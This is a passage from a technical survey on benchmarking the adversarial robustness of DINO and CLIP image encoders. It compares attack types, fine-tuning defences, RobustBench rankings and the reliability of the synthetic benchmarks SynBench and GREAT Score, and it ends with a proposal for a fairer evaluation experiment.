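Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, ran both attacks on DINO and its successor DINOv2, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 in ℓ∞. They also fine-tuned one DINO encoder with DeACL, which trains a network to keep its representations of attacked images close to those of the clean images. STL-10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

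| Encoder | Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Under embedding attack (%) | Under head attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 4 | 0 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 94 | 1 | 0 |
| DINO ViT-B/16, DeACL | CIFAR-10 | 91 | 73 | 2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | STL-10 | 99 | 20 | 0 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | STL-10 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| DINO ViT-B/16, DeACL | STL-10 | 97 | 83 | 23 |

A head attack still reduces DeACL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%, though someone who ran only the embedding attack would conclude that DeACL had solved most of the problem. DeACL helped more on STL-10, probably because the fine-tuning also used ImageNet pictures. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) found that detectors of AI-generated images similarly resisted attacks on a vision transformer's raw features much better than attacks through an added linear layer.

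Raw distances also depend on the scale of a network's outputs. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) avoids this by measuring the angle between clean and attacked representations. For DINOv2, an attack that used no information about the downstream tasks rotated the representations by nearly 90 degrees and ruined both classification and segmentation.

The head attack is the better standard for a benchmark such as SynBench, whose users intend to attach a linear classifier. However, each attack's result applies to one head and one dataset, so a tester needs several of each to generalize about the network.

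### Recent results for DINO and CLIP encoders

CLIP networks learn to match pictures with captions, and they can classify pictures without a trained head. The user writes a caption for each class, and the network picks the class whose caption embedding is closest to the picture's. The caption embeddings therefore act as the weights of a linear classifier.

TeCoA and FARE are two common methods of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP. TeCoA trains the image encoder to classify attacked pictures correctly, while FARE trains it to give an attacked picture the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025) tested CLIP encoders with and without FARE, using the first two attacks in AutoAttack. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) used 50 steps of PGD at a higher strength, on 513 pictures that all seven of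 its CLIP-type models classified correctly.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report the most recent figures for DINOv3 in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They started from DINOv3's weights and trained the whole network on attacked ImageNet pictures, including generated ones. All the results below are for ImageNet classes.

| Encoder | Fine-tuning | Attack (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
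|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | none | AutoAttack (first two), 2/255 | 76.4 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | FARE | AutoAttack (first two), 2/255 | 74.7 | 47.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | FARE | AutoAttack (first two), 2/255 | 76.8 | 48.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | FARE | AutoAttack (first two), 2/255 | 73.8 | 41.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | TeCoA | PGD, 8/255 | 100 (selected) | 30.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LEAF | PGD, 8/255 | 100 (selected) | 3.5 |
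| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-B | adversarial training | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 76.3 | 56.4 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | adversarial training | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 76.9 | 55.5 |

Rows with different attack strengths aren't directly comparable. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, LEAF-CLIP, which combines robust image and text encoders, keeps 46.0% accuracy at 2/255 but only 3.5% at 8/255. The DINOv3 figures come from fully retrained classifiers, so they don't measure the robustness of DINOv3's frozen representations.

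Which of two networks ranks higher can depend on the norm used in the attack. The DINOv3 ConvNeXt is 0.9 points ahead of the ViT under an ℓ∞ attack, but under an ℓ2 attack of size 2 the ViT leads by 55.8% to 47.6%.

Which encoder is more robust can also depend on the task. Wang and colleagues placed the CLIP encoders inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and attacked it on questions that every version had answered correctly. The TeCoA encoder had led LEAF-CLIP by 27 points as a classifier, but here it scored 85.3% to LEAF-CLIP's 87.3%. A two-point difference on 686 questions could be chance, though TeCoA's large lead had clearly disappeared.

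Robustness gained on one dataset often fails to carry over to others. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) tested versions of CLIP trained on attacked TinyImageNet images. Under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, the best of them reached 5.0% accuracy on flowers and 0.6% on car models. The original CLIP scored zero on both.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared a ResNet-50 encoder pretrained on labelled images with seven pretrained without labels. They conclude that the encoders trained without labels are consistently more robust on ImageNet, but their averages don't fully support this. The supervised network averaged 34.5% accuracy under attack, more than DINO (34.2%), SwAV (32.6%) and SimCLR (32.1%), though less than the other four. SwAV also lost a larger share of its clean accuracy than the supervised network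 did.

These figures are far above zero because they average over attacks of very different strengths, including universal attacks, which add one fixed pattern to every picture. They are therefore not comparable with AutoAttack results. DINO's ranking also depends on the architecture. Its vision transformer was more robust than its ResNet, while the reverse was true for another method, MoCoV3.

### What RobustBench ranks

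RobustBench is the usual source of real-data rankings. Bunzel's July 2026 count included 98 CIFAR-10 models tested in ℓ∞ and 20 in ℓ2, along with 38 CIFAR-100 models and 30 ImageNet models. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the count date from 2024, but researchers still use the leaderboard as a reference. For example, *Auto-ART* (2026) used ten CIFAR-10 models from a March 2026 snapshot to test its own robustness measure.

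Newer models have not surpassed the best older entries on the leaderboard. The best CIFAR-10 model from Huang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 72.0% at 8/255, which is below the leader's. On ImageNet, their DINOv3 ConvNeXt-B is two points more robust than a leaderboard model of the same design (54.5%), but less robust than a larger Swin-L on the leaderboard (58.9%).

The RobustBench leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, because attacks designed specifically against such defences have often broken them. Its competitive models all rely on adversarial training. SynBench, by contrast, is mainly for ordinary pretrained encoders. These all score close to zero at RobustBench's usual attack strengths, so the scores show that the encoders are fragile but can't be used to rank them.

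Attacks with small perturbation budgets can reveal differences in robustness between models. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe on frozen features from a diffusion model and found it more robust than an ordinarily trained classifier under weak attacks, though not competitive with adversarial training. They held fixed the noise that the diffusion model normally adds to its input, because changing it at random could have made the attacks fail and the features look more robust than they were.

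### Random and worst-case perturbations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier stays correct under a random perturbation:

PR(x) = P( classifier(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from a chosen distribution.

A classifier is robust in the worst case if no permitted perturbation δ causes an error. In high dimensions, a classifier can fail this test and still almost never err under random perturbations of the same size. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 picture lies an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 from a flat decision boundary. An attacker allowed a perturbation of length 0.5 always succeeds. A random perturbation of that length typically moves the picture only about 0.009 towards or away from the boundary, because it is spread over 3,072 dimensions. The chance that it crosses the boundary is less than one in 10²⁷.

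In current encoders, too, resistance to corruption is little evidence of resistance to attacks. *DINOv3* reports an error measure of 19.6 on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, down from 24.1 for DINOv2. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that DINOv2 performed well under blur, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale, but that plain PGD destroyed its performance.

For *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven datasets, using 13 training methods. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to both attacks and random perturbations, but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Models trained with methods designed for random perturbations had higher clean accuracy but were less robust to attacks. Robustness to random noise is therefore a poor guide to worst-case robustness, particularly across networks trained in different ways.

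SynBench's accuracy is a measure of probabilistic robustness. Each synthetic image is a class-centre image plus Gaussian noise, so the benchmark measures how often the classifier still predicts the correct class after a random perturbation of the centre. Comparing SynBench with AutoAttack therefore tests whether an average-case measurement predicts a worst-case one.

### How stable the real-data ranking is

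The ranking of models by robustness depends somewhat on the attack used. Wang and colleagues compared their PGD results for 14 ImageNet models with RobustBench's AutoAttack figures. The two rankings agreed on the order of 88 of the 91 pairs of models, with a rank correlation of 0.98, even though the PGD attack was twice as strong and used different images.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) ran PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A Wide-ResNet was more accurate than a small XCiT transformer under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). Rankings also depend on the sample. Another Wide-ResNet beat a Swin-B by 1.2 points under AutoAttack on these pictures, but the Swin-B leads by 0.2 points on RobustBench. With 1,000 pictures, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so such reversals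 are unsurprising.

Li and colleagues used this kind of instability to defend GREAT Score. They ran AutoAttack on 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet test images, repeated this 100 times, and compared each ranking with the one from all 50,000. The rank correlation was 0.907 ± 0.0256.

Sampling error alone can hardly explain that figure. Li and colleagues rank five ImageNet models elsewhere in the paper, and five models would fit the numbers here exactly, since 93 trials with a correlation of 0.9 and seven with a correlation of 1 have a mean of 0.907 and a standard deviation of 0.0256. If these trials did rank five models, two neighbouring models swapped places in 93 of the 100 trials. A random subset should usually preserve the order of the full set, so the full ranking probably came from a slightly different measurement.

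A rough calculation also suggests much smaller sampling errors. The two closest of those five models have robust accuracies of 26.2% and 25.3% on RobustBench. If attacks succeed against only one of the two on 15% of pictures, the standard error of the difference on 10,000 pictures is about 0.35 points, and their order would reverse in fewer than one trial in 100.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9485 between the AutoAttack rankings at ℓ2 strengths of 0.3 and 0.7. The differences between the two rankings are not necessarily noise. One network may keep 90% accuracy at 0.3 and 60% at 0.7, while another keeps 85% and 70%. The first is then more robust at 0.3 and the second at 0.7, so no single ranking is correct for both strengths.

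We can estimate how much disagreement with a synthetic score this could explain by treating two versions of the real ranking as noisy measurements of the same quantity, with independent errors. If the two versions correlate at ρ, a perfect synthetic score would correlate with either of them at about √ρ, which is 0.95 for ρ = 0.907 and 0.97 for ρ = 0.9485. A synthetic score whose correlation with the underlying quantity is 0.70 would show a correlation of 0.67 or 0.68 with the real ranking.

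Instability of this size therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement. Correcting for it would raise GREAT Score's untuned correlation with RobustBench from 0.62 to about 0.65, and SynBench's correlation with AutoAttack on five vision transformers from 0.13 to 0.14. SynBench's higher correlations with the CW attack, which range from 0.74 to 0.84, would also change little.

Changing the pictures has a much larger effect. When Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on generated CIFAR-10 pictures at the same attack strength as RobustBench, the ranking of the 17 models had a correlation of only 0.73 with RobustBench's. Even a score that perfectly predicted attacks on the generated pictures would therefore have a correlation of only 0.73 with RobustBench's ranking. The small number of models adds uncertainty, since a correlation of 0.62 across 17 models has a 90% confidence interval of about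 0.28 to 0.82.

### A fairer comparison

Of these encoder families, only the original DINO has a SynBench score, and GREAT Score's published rankings include no DINO or CLIP encoders. Wang and colleagues applied the GREAT Score formula to their CLIP-type models using ordinary photographs, ten at a time, and treated each model's own prediction as the true class. The formula ordered 76% of pairs the same way as PGD for portraits and 45% for photographs of places, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This does not test the synthetic benchmark because it used neither generated pictures nor known labels.

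A fair experiment would need about 30 frozen encoders, including DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and their adversarially fine-tuned versions. With 30 networks, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 90% interval of about 0.50 to 0.83. The tester would fix the synthetic distribution in advance and then:

1. Train linear heads in the same way on the synthetic data and on several real datasets.
2. Attack every head through the network, and record the smallest successful perturbation of each picture in ℓ2 and in ℓ∞. Unlike robust accuracy at 8/255, these sizes can separate the undefended encoders.
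3. Compare the synthetic and real rankings separately for ordinary and adversarially fine-tuned encoders. Otherwise, the large gap between the two groups could produce a high correlation by itself.
4. Check whether the synthetic score predicts robustness better than clean accuracy does, and better than cheap measures on real photographs. Wang and colleagues' own measure checks whether the edges in a network's input gradient match those in the picture. For the CLIP-type models, it ordered 77 to 80% of pairs as PGD did, using ten unlabelled photographs.

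The experiment would take a lot of computing time but would be feasible. AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, to test one large ImageNet model on 1,000 pictures. At that rate, testing 30 encoders would take about a week per dataset.

As in the comparison of synthetic face datasets, the correlation to aim for is the one between the rankings on different real datasets.
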